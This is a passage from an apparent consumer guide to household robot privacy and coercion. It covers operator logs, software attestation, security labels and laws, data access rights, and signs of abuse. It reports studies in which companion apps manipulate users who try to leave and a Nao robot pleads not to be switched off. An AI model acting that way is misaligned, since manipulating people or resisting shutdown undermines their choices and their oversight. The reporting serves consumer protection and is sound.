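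Suppose someone at the maker changes "bedroom" to "hallway" in entry 3. The fingerprint of that entry becomes C402, but entry 4 still contains 7B1E, so the two no longer match. He can rewrite entry 4 as well, but that changes the log's final fingerprint. If the resident's phone saved the original final fingerprint, E65C, when the session ended, she can still detect the change. Without that copy, he could rewrite the whole log and leave no mismatch.

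The chain can't reveal an event that the robot never recorded. A maker can reduce this risk by adding a separate chip that holds back every remote command until the chip has recorded it. The chip should do the same for the video feed, because an operator who only watches sends no commands.

Even an intact log doesn't prove everything in the table. Someone else may have used operator 17's credential, or the robot may have misjudged which room it was in. The log also doesn't record why the operator went there. But the resident can now ask the maker what operator 17 was doing between 18:30 and 18:41, a question much harder to dismiss than a general worry about privacy. A better robot would have disconnected the operator at 18:30, before he or she reached the bedroom.

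### What the proofs leave out

A matching fingerprint shows which program is running, but much of a modern robot's behaviour comes from a learned model, a huge set of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary instructions. If the fingerprint covers the model, a resident can know that her robot has the same one that a laboratory tested, but not what it will do in situations the laboratory didn't try. 1X also says that NEO uses memory to personalise its interactions. That memory differs from home to home, so no published fingerprint can match it.

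An intruder can sometimes exploit a bug to make parts of a program run in the wrong order. This doesn't alter the program, so its fingerprint stays correct. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* describes control-flow attestation, which also checks the order in which the instructions ran.

The app that checks the robot often comes from the robot's maker, and a dishonest maker could program it to show a green tick whatever the robot replied. Publishing the method is better because another company can then write a checking app. Apple's users depend on Apple for both the server software and the device that checks it, although outsiders can inspect the server software.

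Residents also have to trust whoever made the security chip. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run on Google's servers. For parts that could leak users' data, Apple bases the proof on security hardware from at least two independent suppliers, so a fault in one supplier's chip should not be enough to fake the proof. Apple alone still approves the software. It said the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

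Checking a robot's own software also misses problems on its maker's servers. Every DJI Romo vacuum could have passed even a perfect software check while DJI's servers were giving a stranger access to its camera. Matter's certificates cover the device in the home, and Apple's proof covers the servers. A robot that sends camera images to its maker needs both types of check.

None of these checks shows what the maker wants. A company could publish a program that uploads every conversation, sign it, list it in a public log and pass every test. The resident would know which program was recording her, and researchers could tell her what it did, but she would have to decide for herself whether the company's reasons were acceptable.

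### What home robots offer in late 2026

No home robot on sale in late 2026 appears to let residents both check its running software against a public log and read a tamper-evident record of its operators, though a survey of every model might find an exception. Matter-certified vacuums come closest on software, but their proof may apply only at set-up. NEO owners approve each session in which an expert operates the robot remotely, but 1X does not appear to give them a way to verify which employee has connected.

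Boston Dynamics and Apple already use much of the technology, but makers have to install the keys and chips at the factory. Robots that leave without secure hardware may never be able to provide a trustworthy attestation, and production is moving quickly. The Chinese company PrimeBOT took only 14 days to go from its 5,000th personal robot to its 10,000th, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*.

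A buyer can put these questions to the maker in writing:

- Can an app from another company check which software the robot is running?
- Do you publish the fingerprint of every release, and can outsiders inspect the software?
- Does each remote operator have a separate credential, and does the robot itself end the session at the agreed time?
- Can everyone in the home read the record of remote sessions, and can they save a copy that you cannot change?

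Users cannot tell from a claim such as "Our robots use bank-grade encryption" which software a robot is running or who is giving it orders, because encryption works equally well whether the robot is running the published software or a special version for one household.

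## Using labels, certificates and legal rights

Buyers who can't get a clear answer from a robot's maker can turn to outside checks and legal rights. A laboratory may have scanned the robot's software, a regulator may be able to fine the maker, and residents in much of Europe can demand a copy of what the robot recorded about them. But some labels are awarded without any test of the product, and a new American label will not appear in shops before 2027.

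### Security labels and minimum rules

| Scheme | Who checks | What they check | Main gap | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Cyber Trust Mark | A laboratory, then a label administrator | Security of the device, its app and the maker's servers | Outside services the maker doesn't control | Voluntary, and not yet available |
| UK product security rules | The maker, with a regulator behind it | Passwords, fault reporting and update period | All other security | Compulsory since 29 April 2024 |
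| Singapore label, Levels 1 and 2 | A laboratory reads the maker's evidence | Basic security, or a full international standard | No independent test of the device | In force, voluntary for robots |
| Singapore label, Levels 3 and 4 | A laboratory | A software scan, plus a simulated attack at Level 4 | The scan does not cover the maker's servers | In force, voluntary for robots |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Usually the maker | Secure design, updates and handling of faults | Most products need no outside test | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |

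None of these schemes judges why a company collects data.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications in the United States, created the Cyber Trust Mark in *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024). The mark is a voluntary label for wireless consumer products, with a QR code that leads to a public registry. Under the process the FCC adopted, an accredited laboratory tests the product before an administrator grants the label.

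No product can earn the Cyber Trust Mark yet. Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) explains that the first lead administrator, UL, withdrew in December 2025, partly because the FCC's chairman was concerned about UL's ties to China. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) named ioXt as the replacement in April, and ioXt released its proposed tests on 26 October. The FCC still has to seek comments on those tests.

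A separate consultation covers the label's design and later checks. *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) gives the consultation's publication date as 23 November, so comments are due by 23 December. The commissioner in charge, Olivia Trusty, wants labels on products in 2027, so a seller who puts the mark on a robot in December 2026 is making a false claim.

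Once it arrives, the mark should cover the machine and the app and servers it needs, because the FCC's definition of a product includes them all. A fault like the one on DJI's servers would therefore be within scope. The definition excludes outside components that the maker doesn't control, so the mark on a companion robot that talks through ChatGPT might cover the robot and its app but not ChatGPT.

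The FCC proposes that makers renew the label every three years and that administrators test samples of products already on sale. A robot's software may change many times between renewals, so a buyer should look for the test date and software version. A missing label will be weak evidence of poor security, because medical devices and products from companies on certain US national-security lists can't carry it. Other makers may choose not to apply because the label doesn't protect them from lawsuits.

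The UK has minimum security rules instead of a label. The government's guidance page, *Regulations*, lists three requirements: no universal or easily guessed passwords, a published way to report security problems, and a published minimum period for security updates. The rules cover consumer products that can connect to a network, and household robots are not among the exceptions. The maker must provide a statement of compliance, which may be digital. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules, and *The security rules every company selling connected devices must now follow* says fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

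DJI's Romo vacuum could have met all three requirements while its servers were giving a stranger access to other people's cameras. The stranger used his own login, so a better password would not have stopped him. The update period is more useful to a buyer. If a maker guarantees security updates for three years, a $20,000 robot costs about $6,700 for each year of guaranteed support.

In Singapore, the level on a product's cybersecurity label matters more than the label itself. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025) sets out four levels. At Levels 1 and 2, the maker declares that the product meets the requirements and supplies evidence, such as screenshots and written descriptions. According to the agency's *CLS(IoT) Updates*, an approved laboratory has had to review these applications since April 2025, but it still doesn't have to test the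 device.

At Level 3, the laboratory uses automated tools to check the robot's software and its phone app for common programming errors, known faults in code from other companies and known malware. The agency allows about three to five working days for this. It expects a product that passes to resist unskilled attackers with ready-made tools, which is a modest standard for a robot that can handle objects. Level 4 adds a penetration test, in which testers attack the product without inside knowledge. Buyers may want to ask whether that test included the maker's servers.

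The maker must also give the Level 3 laboratory a fingerprint of every file and a list of what the app may use, such as the camera or location. If the maker published both, residents could check whether their own robot runs the tested software and whether the app's access matches their permission list.

Singapore's cybersecurity label shows its level as asterisks, along with a registration number, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme (CLS) For Consumers*. Singapore accepts a German label as equivalent to Level 2 and a Korean "Basic" certificate as equivalent to Level 3. It requires labels for home routers, and the minimum will rise from Level 1 to Level 2 by 2027, according to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026) from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The higher minimum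 helps anyone who relies on the router to measure a robot's data traffic.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will be broader than the UK rules when its main duties begin. It covers a maker's own servers where the product needs them to work. The CE mark on a robot will then also be the maker's declaration that the product meets this law. Most makers will be able to assess their own products, although many people read a CE mark as proof of an outside test.

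The reporting duty already applies, including to robots sold years ago. A maker that learns someone is exploiting a fault must warn the authorities within 24 hours and also inform affected users. But the duty depends on evidence of a malicious attacker. The Romo fault came to light before the duty began, and it might not have triggered a report even afterwards, because DJI reported no misuse. A household that has received no warning therefore can't conclude that its robot has no serious faults.

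### Safety, persuasion and disclosure

Security law deals mainly with intruders. Other rules cover injuries caused by a robot that is working normally and what it says to the people around it.

| Rule or standard | What it reaches | Who checks | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | The physical robot and its safety software, with an exception for household appliances | The maker, or an outside body for some learned safety functions | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
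| ISO 13482 | The physical robot | A certification body, if the maker hires one | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation through speech or movement | National authorities | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Direct interaction, mainly conversation | National authorities | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| IEEE 7001 | The whole autonomous system | The maker or an outside assessor | Voluntary |
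| New York and California companion-chatbot laws | Conversation only | State authorities in New York, and users who sue in California | In force |

Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) describes two changes in the Machinery Regulation that matter for robots. Makers must design machines so that a cyberattack doesn't create a dangerous situation, and they must get outside certification for safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". Gowling WLG reads the certification rule as covering any machine learning used for safety, but a narrower reading would exclude a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory. A buyer should therefore ask whether an outside body examined the robot's collision avoidance.

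The regulation may not cover every household robot. It excludes domestic appliances that fall under other EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, which probably include robot vacuums. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to a humanoid that washes dishes. A buyer can ask for the robot's EU declaration of conformity, which lists the laws the maker has applied.

ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization, sets safety requirements for personal care robots. The 2014 edition covers robots that fetch and carry things, physically assist people or transport them, but not toys. It addresses hazards such as collisions, instability and batteries. A robot could therefore meet the standard and still send video of a bedroom to strangers. ISO has been working on a revision that would cover service robots more generally. A buyer should check that a certificate names the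 exact model and edition, and ask whether the assessment included remote operation as well as autonomous movement.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation.

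A companion robot that begs a resident not to cancel a €10 subscription may be manipulating her, but a court would probably find the harm too small to count as a violation. A robot that used her dementia to get her to hand over her savings would be a much clearer case.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not this duty. Makers of household robots can often rely on the exception, since most people realise that a robot's voice comes from a machine.

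Article 50(1) also doesn't require anyone to tell a resident when a 1X expert is speaking through NEO, so she may think she is hearing the AI. Another part of the article requires organisations that use AI to recognise emotions to tell the people concerned. This rule doesn't apply to an owner who uses the robot privately, so a guest may never learn that a companion robot is analysing her emotions.

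IEEE 7001, a standard from an engineers' association, grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for groups such as users, bystanders and accident investigators. A good manual can be enough for a low grade in the user category. Higher grades require the system to explain what it has just done, or what it would do in a situation the user describes. The standard requires honest information about the causes of behaviour, so an explanation that merely sounds plausible shouldn't count. Since a robot's stated reasons can be wrong, buyers may want to ask how the assessor checked them.

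The New York and California laws concern people who form relationships with chatbots. New York requires companies to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours in a long conversation. California requires companies to disclose this if a reasonable person might be misled, and to remind users they know are minors every three hours. Both states require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

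These laws may cover a companion robot's conversations, but California's excludes simple voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke emotional responses. Neither law regulates where the robot goes or who can use its cameras.

### An access request, step by step

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, and UK law gives a similar right. Anyone the data identifies can ask, including a flatmate or guest without an account. The request goes to the robot's maker rather than its owner, because the GDPR doesn't normally apply to an owner's purely private use of a robot.

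Suppose a resident wants to check a companion robot against her permission list. She sends the maker an email asking for:

1. A copy of all video, sound, transcripts, maps and activity records that relate to her since 1 September.
2. The purpose for which the company used each kind of data, and whether it trained an AI model on any of it.
3. The name of every outside company that received the data.
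4. The date, time and purpose of each occasion when a person viewed it, live or later.
5. How long the company will keep each kind of data.

Two 2023 rulings by the EU's highest court support the third and fourth items. In one, the court held that people can normally learn who actually received their data, rather than only a vague category such as "service partners". In the other, it held that they can learn when and why a company's staff looked at their data, but usually not the employees' names. The resident can still ask for an operator's number.

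If the company receives her email on 4 December 2026, it must respond by 4 January 2027. It can take two more months, until 4 March, if the request is complex or she has made several, but it must tell her about the delay and the reason by 4 January. The first copy is free. The company may ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who she is. It may also blur other people. A guest without an account should give the address and the times of her visits so that the company can find her data.

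When the reply arrives, she compares it with her list. The replies here are invented:

| Entry on her list | The company's reply | What she does next |
|---|---|---|
| Experts watch only during booked sessions | Two sessions in November, though the household booked one | Asks who opened the second, and under whose approval |
| The company deletes session video after 30 days | A clip from September is still on file | Asks for the reason and requests deletion |
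| No AI training after the opt-out | Data used for "service improvement" | Asks whether that phrase includes training |
| Only the company's own staff see video | A contractor labelled four clips | Adds the contractor and complains about the false entry |
| The microphones are off | No sound recordings | Leaves the claim unconfirmed |

The first four replies are useful because a company has little reason to invent facts that make it look bad. The last is weak evidence because a company that was secretly recording might give the same answer. If she has her own evidence, such as a router log showing six minutes of video-sized traffic on a day without a session, she can use it to check whether the reply is complete. She shouldn't mention the log in her request, so that the company can't tailor its answer to it.

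If the company doesn't reply, or its answer contradicts a user's evidence, she can complain to her national data protection authority, which can demand company records that she can't see.

### Rights under the EU Data Act

An access request covers data about a person, but much of a robot's data describes the machine itself. The EU Data Act gives users a right to data from connected products, including technical data. Mondaq's *Who Holds The Data?* reports that the Act has applied generally since 12 September 2025. Companies must also design products put on the EU market after 12 September 2026 so that users can access the data easily, and directly where relevant and technically feasible.

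Before a buyer signs, the company must describe the type, format and volume of data the product generates, how it stores the data and for how long. These answers can fill some of the blanks marked "Ask" on the household's permission list. The household can also compare the stated volume with the uploads its router counts. If the company estimates that a robot generates 10 megabytes a day but the router counts 900 megabytes of daily uploads, the difference needs an explanation. Uploads below the estimate prove little, since the robot may keep most of its data on board.

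After buying the robot, the user can request logs of battery use, errors or movements and pass them to an independent repairer. This right doesn't cover conclusions that the company draws from the data, such as a guess about someone's mood, and the smallest companies are largely exempt. Only people who own or rent the robot, or receive its services, have this right, so a guest will usually have to rely on the GDPR.

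### When a robot toy's app shared children's locations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, took action in 2025 against Apitor, a Chinese company that sells programmable robot toys for children aged 6 to 14. Apitor's privacy policies claimed to comply with the US children's privacy rule, which requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal information from a child under 13. According to the complaint, Apitor's Android app sent children's precise locations to another Chinese company without telling their parents.

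The app required Android users to turn on location sharing to connect to the toy. It also contained JPush, a software development kit (ready-made code for functions such as notifications). According to the complaint, JPush's developer could use the locations for any purpose, including advertising. The FTC says the maker must get consent even when another company collects the data.

Apitor agreed to a proposed settlement under which it must notify parents, obtain their consent and check any outside software. It must also delete the data it collected unlawfully unless it informs parents and they consent. The order includes a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because Apitor could not pay. Apitor will owe the full amount if it lied about its finances. The case led to these enforceable duties only after the location data had left the families' phones.

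A parent who monitored only the toy's traffic would have missed this, because the phone was sending the locations. The demand for location access was an ambiguous clue, since older versions of Android required location permission to search for Bluetooth devices. The parent could have checked the phone's traffic for unfamiliar servers, or asked Apitor which outside companies' code the app contained.

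A regulator can sometimes ban a toy without proving that anyone misused it. In 2017, Germany's Federal Network Agency banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll, because German law prohibits listening devices disguised as everyday objects. The doll had a hidden microphone, and strangers nearby could connect to it over insecure Bluetooth.

False claims about autonomy can also break advertising rules. Mondaq's *Commercially Connected shorts* (2026) summarises guidance from the UK's Advertising Standards Authority that advertisers must not exaggerate what AI can do and must make important limitations clear. If an advertisement shows a robot folding laundry without revealing that a person is controlling it, a viewer can complain to the authority.

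### Why a security certificate says nothing about purpose

Security testers look for ways to make a product do something its maker didn't intend, but the alleged problem in the Apitor case was what the app did when it worked as designed. Under Singapore's Level 3, the maker would have had to list JPush among the app's components and location among its permissions. But a commercial kit that collects locations is neither known malware nor a programming error, so the app might well have passed.

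Suppose two companies sell the same certified robot, with identical software and equally secure servers. One uses kitchen video to teach the robot to handle cups, while the other uses it to work out which families have money troubles and sells the results to lenders. The laboratory would give both robots the same certificate, because the companies differ only in what they do with the video after it has safely reached them. The certificate could help the second company if buyers take it as a sign of good intentions.

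Data protection law requires a company to state its purposes for using personal data and restricts its use for incompatible ones. A resident can save the company's statement and report evidence that contradicts it. But the proof of what a company did with her video is usually in its contracts, payments and internal messages, and she will normally need a regulator or a court to get them.

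## Telling a coercive system from a benign one

Residents may not be able to read a company's internal messages, but they can see what happens to someone who says no to its robot. The result can be hard to interpret because some restrictions protect people, and even a polite, obedient robot can help one resident control another.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Suppose a companion robot tries to get a resident to leave its camera on overnight. It might say that the camera lets it call for help if she falls, and that she can turn the camera off in the settings. This is persuasion, which means influencing someone with honest reasons that she can weigh and reject. The claim about calling for help would be deceptive if the robot couldn't detect falls.

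Manipulation bypasses or exploits a user's judgement. For example, a robot might say that it gets frightened in the dark when she covers its camera. The robot gives her no reason to think the camera is useful, and relies on her sympathy for a fear it has only claimed to feel.

A system coerces a user by threatening her or by removing her acceptable alternatives. If she needs the robot's arm to reach the toilet at night, and the robot will help only with the camera on, she has no real choice about the camera, even if the robot explains the rule politely.

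If a household robot won't help a user who objects to its camera, whether that is coercive depends on the reason. The robot may need its camera to walk safely, which is a limit of the machine. But if it could walk without sending the pictures anywhere, and the maker still withholds help until she agrees to upload them, the maker is penalizing her for refusing. To tell the difference, she can ask whether losing the robot's help is an unavoidable result of her refusal or a consequence someone added.

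### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

The best measurements of this kind of manipulation come from chat apps, not robots. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. An AI model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand.

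In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used one. Across all six apps, the rate was 31%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Some replies ignored the goodbye.

Longer chats can bring in more money from advertisements and subscriptions, and Flourish was the only app that sold no premium extras. But income can't explain all of the differences between the apps, because Replika used manipulative replies more than twice as often as Chai, even though Chai showed advertisements and Replika did not.

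The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment. Each participant then said goodbye, received one of six replies, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
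| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The paper's headline claim is that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times. That figure seems to refer to the number of messages, since the time people stayed rose only about sixfold. Curiosity kept people chatting after the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to send extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed.

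De Freitas and his co-authors also read 250 conversations that had continued after the goodbye. In about three-quarters, the participant said again that they were leaving. Only 4% of people who had received the "one more thing" reply reacted negatively, compared with 33% of those whom the companion had "grabbed". The "one more thing" reply kept people in the conversation longest but annoyed them least, so a resident can't rely on feeling annoyed to notice manipulation.

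An extra minute is a short delay, and the participants didn't have to leave by a set time. The experiment also doesn't show how people would respond to a robot that can follow them to the door. A household can test a companion robot by saying goodbye to it ten times over a week and writing down each reply. If the robot used these tactics as often as the five apps did on average, the household would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one. At Chai's rate, the chance would be 77%.

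### A robot that asks to stay on

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with a robot. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid. A hidden experimenter controlled what it said. A voice from a loudspeaker then told the participants they could switch the robot off if they liked.

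In one experiment, a Nao robot objected to being switched off, saying "Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard this, 13 left it on (30%), compared with one of the 42 people whose robot stayed silent (2%). Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after an objection and 4.7 seconds without one. Several who left it on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will.

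The sample was small, so the true share who would leave an objecting robot on could be from about 19% to 45%. The participants also had no strong reason to switch it off. Someone who wanted privacy while dressing might be less swayed by the robot's objection, though having lived with it for a year rather than ten minutes might make her more reluctant to switch it off.

Half of the participants had first met a chatty Nao that joked about pizza, and the other half had met a businesslike one. This made no significant difference to whether they switched the robot off, but they hesitated longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when the businesslike version objected. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that its emotional plea clashed with people's earlier impression of it. A plain, serious robot can therefore exert emotional pressure too.

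A robot that pleads to stay on but shuts down on time passes a stop test, yet the plea can still make a resident less willing to use the switch. If the maker programmed the plea to keep the robot running, the plea is manipulation. A warning such as "I am still holding a hot pan" is different because it gives the resident a good reason to wait a few seconds.

Dula, Rosero and Phillips (2023), in *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior*, argue that designers could exploit people's one-sided emotional bonds with robots, particularly those of children and older people. Like the argument about cuteness, theirs doesn't measure how often designers do this. Robots that recognise emotions would add a risk, because they could time an appeal for when someone looks lonely.

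### Restrictions that may be benign

A robot that moves between a toddler and a hot stove leaves the child no choice. Whether this counts as coercion under the definition depends on whether touching the stove is an "acceptable" alternative. The toddler may well think it is, so applying the definition requires deciding whose view of "acceptable" counts.

A robot that keeps a young child away from a hot stove is easy to defend. A burn would be serious and the child can't understand the danger, so an adult's judgement should prevail. The robot also blocks only the stove, and only while it is hot. It would be much harder to defend if it kept the child out of the kitchen all day, or stopped a 15-year-old from frying an egg.

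Medication reminders usually begin as persuasion. "It's eight o'clock and you haven't taken your blood-pressure tablet" gives an adult useful information, and if she understands the risk, she can still decide to skip the dose. A reminder that sounds every minute until she takes the tablet works by wearing her down. "Your daughter will cry if you have a stroke" exploits her guilt, even if it is true.

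A neutrally worded reminder can also be part of coercion. Suppose a robot reminds a woman to take her medicine and reports every missed dose to her daughter, who has threatened to move her mother into a nursing home if she misses any more. The daughter is using the robot to enforce that threat. The mother can learn more by pressing "not today" and finding out who is told than by analysing what the robot says.

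A robot that keeps a person with dementia indoors is harder to judge. She may be unable to cross an icy road safely at night but still able to decide to sit in the garden at noon. A robot that blocks the front door at all hours would stop her in both cases, and it could trap her in a fire.

If a household robot is used to keep a woman in care from going out, a benign arrangement would start with a qualified person assessing which decisions she can make. The family would try gentler measures first, such as an alert to a carer who can walk with her. They would set a date to review the restriction and give someone outside the family the power to challenge it. A robot that offers tea whenever she reaches for her coat is gentler than a locked door, but it still bypasses her judgement. That may be kind when going out is dangerous, but it is hard to justify if the only reason is her carers' convenience.

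A son who keeps his mother indoors for her safety may look just like one who wants to keep her away from her lawyer, and both will say they are worried about her. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to coercive control, notes that partners who want to track someone describe the tracking as love, worry or protection and seldom call it control, which makes the control harder to recognise.

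The son's explanation is therefore almost no evidence either way. His reaction to a safe alternative is better evidence. When a trusted neighbour offers to take his mother out twice a week, he has good reason to accept if he wants to protect her and to refuse if he wants to isolate her.

### A lawful robot in an abusive home

Suppose a man buys a humanoid robot and sets up its only account. He has it follow his partner from room to room, tell him whenever she goes near the front door, and remind her when he expects her home. She once shut the robot in a cupboard, and he shouted at her for hours, so now she leaves it alone.

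A fully authorised robot can still be used for coercion. Suppose a man uses his household robot to coerce a woman who lives with him. He bought the robot lawfully, its software is genuine, and its log correctly records him as the source of every order. Better security would not help her, because he isn't an intruder, and it might even make his control harder to escape.

Orders to a household robot can form a coercive pattern even if each one looks harmless. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, defines coercive control as a pattern of abusive behaviour over time that creates fear and denies independence. For example, one reminder about the last bus home is helpful to a resident, but thirty a month, with an argument whenever she ignores one, limit where she can go.

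Winkle and Mulvihill (2024), in *Anticipating the Use of Robots in Domestic Abuse*, set out a typology of abuse that involves robots. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) summarises its three roles for the robot, and each could occur in an ordinary home:

- The robot is the abuser's avatar. He speaks to his partner through it while he is abroad, so she never feels that he has left.
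- The robot is a tool for surveillance or other harmful acts. He uses it to film her or to stand in her way.
- The robot is a cherished object. He breaks the companion robot that her child loves, or threatens to.

The last of these needs no camera, network or AI, so no technical test of the robot would detect it.

The University of Bristol's *Exploring Robots and Gendered Harm* describes the typology as "horizon-scanning", meaning it anticipates risks, so it can't show how often abusers use robots. Abusers do use other technology. In an Australian study cited by eSafety, 42% of women who had experienced coercive control said their partner had abused or threatened them online, or used technology to control or stalk them. The typology could also apply in social care, where a carer may have similar power over the person who needs help.

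In community workshops for *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to improve people's wellbeing, participants worried that someone with a temper might lash out at the robot. The paper leaves open whether violence towards robots encourages violence towards people, but an abuser who smashes a robot to frighten the person who loves it is already threatening her. Morris, Williams and Jelen (2025) worked with eight people from a domestic abuse shelter to explore how social robots might help survivors tell others about the abuse. Such a robot could be useful only if the abuser can't read what the survivor tells it.

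A robot could also refuse some of an abuser's orders. *LLM-Driven Robots* treats a robot system as unsafe if its language model rates even one harmful instruction as acceptable. A robot that met this standard should refuse "Don't let her leave." It would probably still obey "Tell me when the front door opens," which is harmless in most homes.

eSafety says that many smart devices lack basic safeguards, such as a signal that their sensors are on and an easily found list of everyone with access. These would help the woman learn what the robot is doing, but they would not make it safe for her to object.

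### Six questions for each resident

A resident who is afraid of how someone at home would react should get specialist help before trying any of these checks. In other homes, each resident can answer the questions separately and in private, because the account holder may honestly answer yes to all six while someone else answers no.

| Can each resident... | What to look for | A harmless reason for "no" |
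|---|---|---|
| Refuse without penalty? | What changes in the following week, including how people behave | The robot can't do the chore without what she refused |
| Switch it off? | Whether it goes off, and whether anyone demands an explanation | It is supporting someone who could fall |
| Leave the home? | Whether she can go without having to account for it | It is keeping a toddler away from a road |
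| Reach outside help? | Whether she can make a call that nobody at home can monitor | The phone network is down |
| See what it records about her? | Whether she can read the records without the owner's login | It is a basic vacuum that keeps no such records |
| Learn who gave an order? | A name or operator number, with a time | The maker never included that feature |

A benign system can easily fail one of these tests. A cheap robot vacuum may have no way to show who started it, because its maker saved money on the app. Failures also differ in urgency. A missing record is a common design fault, but a resident who can't leave or call for help may be in danger, and somebody should look into it at once.

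A coercive system can pass nearly all of these tests. The humanoid in the abusive home shuts down when the woman presses the switch, and it doesn't lock the door or block her calls. Its screen shows her what it has recorded and that every order came from her partner. It passes every test if she considers only the robot, but fails the first if she also considers what her partner does after she refuses. It may fail others if he demands to know where she went or why she switched it off.

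A company can also impose the penalty, as happened to the engineer whose iLife vacuum stopped working after he blocked its logs. He could sweep the floor himself, but a similar shutdown would be far more serious for someone who needed a robot to get out of bed.

### Combining the evidence

Likelihood ratios let a resident combine several observations into one judgement. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 95% chance (odds of 19 to 1) that her robot is benign, meaning nobody is using it to spy on, pressure or control her. She then makes three observations. The percentages in this example are invented.

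| Observation | How often if benign | How often if misused | Ratio | Odds that it is benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | | | | 19 to 1 |
| It has a friendly manner | 80% | 80% | 1 | 19 to 1 |
| It stops reliably when told to | 90% | 45% | 2 | 38 to 1 |
| It sends video-sized uploads while the app marks the camera as off | 1% | 50% | 1/50 | 0.76 to 1 |

Odds of 0.76 to 1 are a probability of 0.76/1.76, or about 43%. The robot's friendly manner didn't change the odds, and the uploads raised them far more than its reliable stopping lowered them. There is still a substantial chance that the robot is benign, since it may have been sending an old recording late or the app may have shown the wrong camera setting. The calculation doesn't show who would be responsible for any misuse, or whether they want to control her or only watch her.

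Multiplying the ratios assumes that the observations are independent given whether the robot is benign or misused. If she already knew which it was, learning that it stops reliably would not change how likely she thought the uploads were.

That may not be true, because someone who is secretly filming her may make sure the robot behaves perfectly in every other way. Reliable stopping might then be as common among robots that film people secretly as among benign ones. Its ratio would be 1 instead of 2, and the final odds would be 0.38 to 1, or about 28%.

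Counting the same evidence twice causes a larger error. If she sees the uploads again on Tuesday and multiplies the odds by 1/50 a second time, the probability that the robot is benign falls from 43% to 1.5%. But if the app shows the wrong camera setting, it will probably do so every day, so Tuesday's uploads add very little evidence. She would learn more from a different kind of check, such as covering the lens to see whether the uploads shrink.

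The starting odds matter as much as the observations. A woman whose partner keeps repeating things she said in private might start with even odds that the robot is benign, and the same three observations would leave only a 4% chance that it is. Someone who starts at 99 to 1 in favor of benign would still be about 80% confident that it is. If the woman chose her starting odds because of the repeated remarks, she shouldn't count them again as evidence.

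Nobody appears to have measured how many household robots are misused, so there are no standard starting odds. In a survey of more than 4,500 Australian adults, also cited by eSafety, 51% had experienced abuse through technology at some time. Of those, 37% said it happened in a current or former intimate relationship, which is about 19% of everyone surveyed. That figure covers all technology over a lifetime, so it can't be used as the starting odds that one robot is being misused this week, but it does show that a resident's suspicion of a partner is not far-fetched.

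### What to do at each level of concern

Whether a precaution makes sense depends on how burdensome it is as well as on the odds that the robot is coercive. Covering a camera takes almost no effort, so it makes sense even when a resident is 95% sure that the robot is benign. She will want stronger evidence before accusing a flatmate or returning a $20,000 machine.

If nothing unusual has happened, the household can keep using the robot, repeat the important tests after updates, and go through the six questions again when someone moves in or becomes more dependent on it.

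If a test gives one strange result with a plausible innocent cause, the user should cover the robot's lens, keep it out of private rooms, write down the date and time, and ask others in the household what they were doing. Then she should repeat the test under different conditions.

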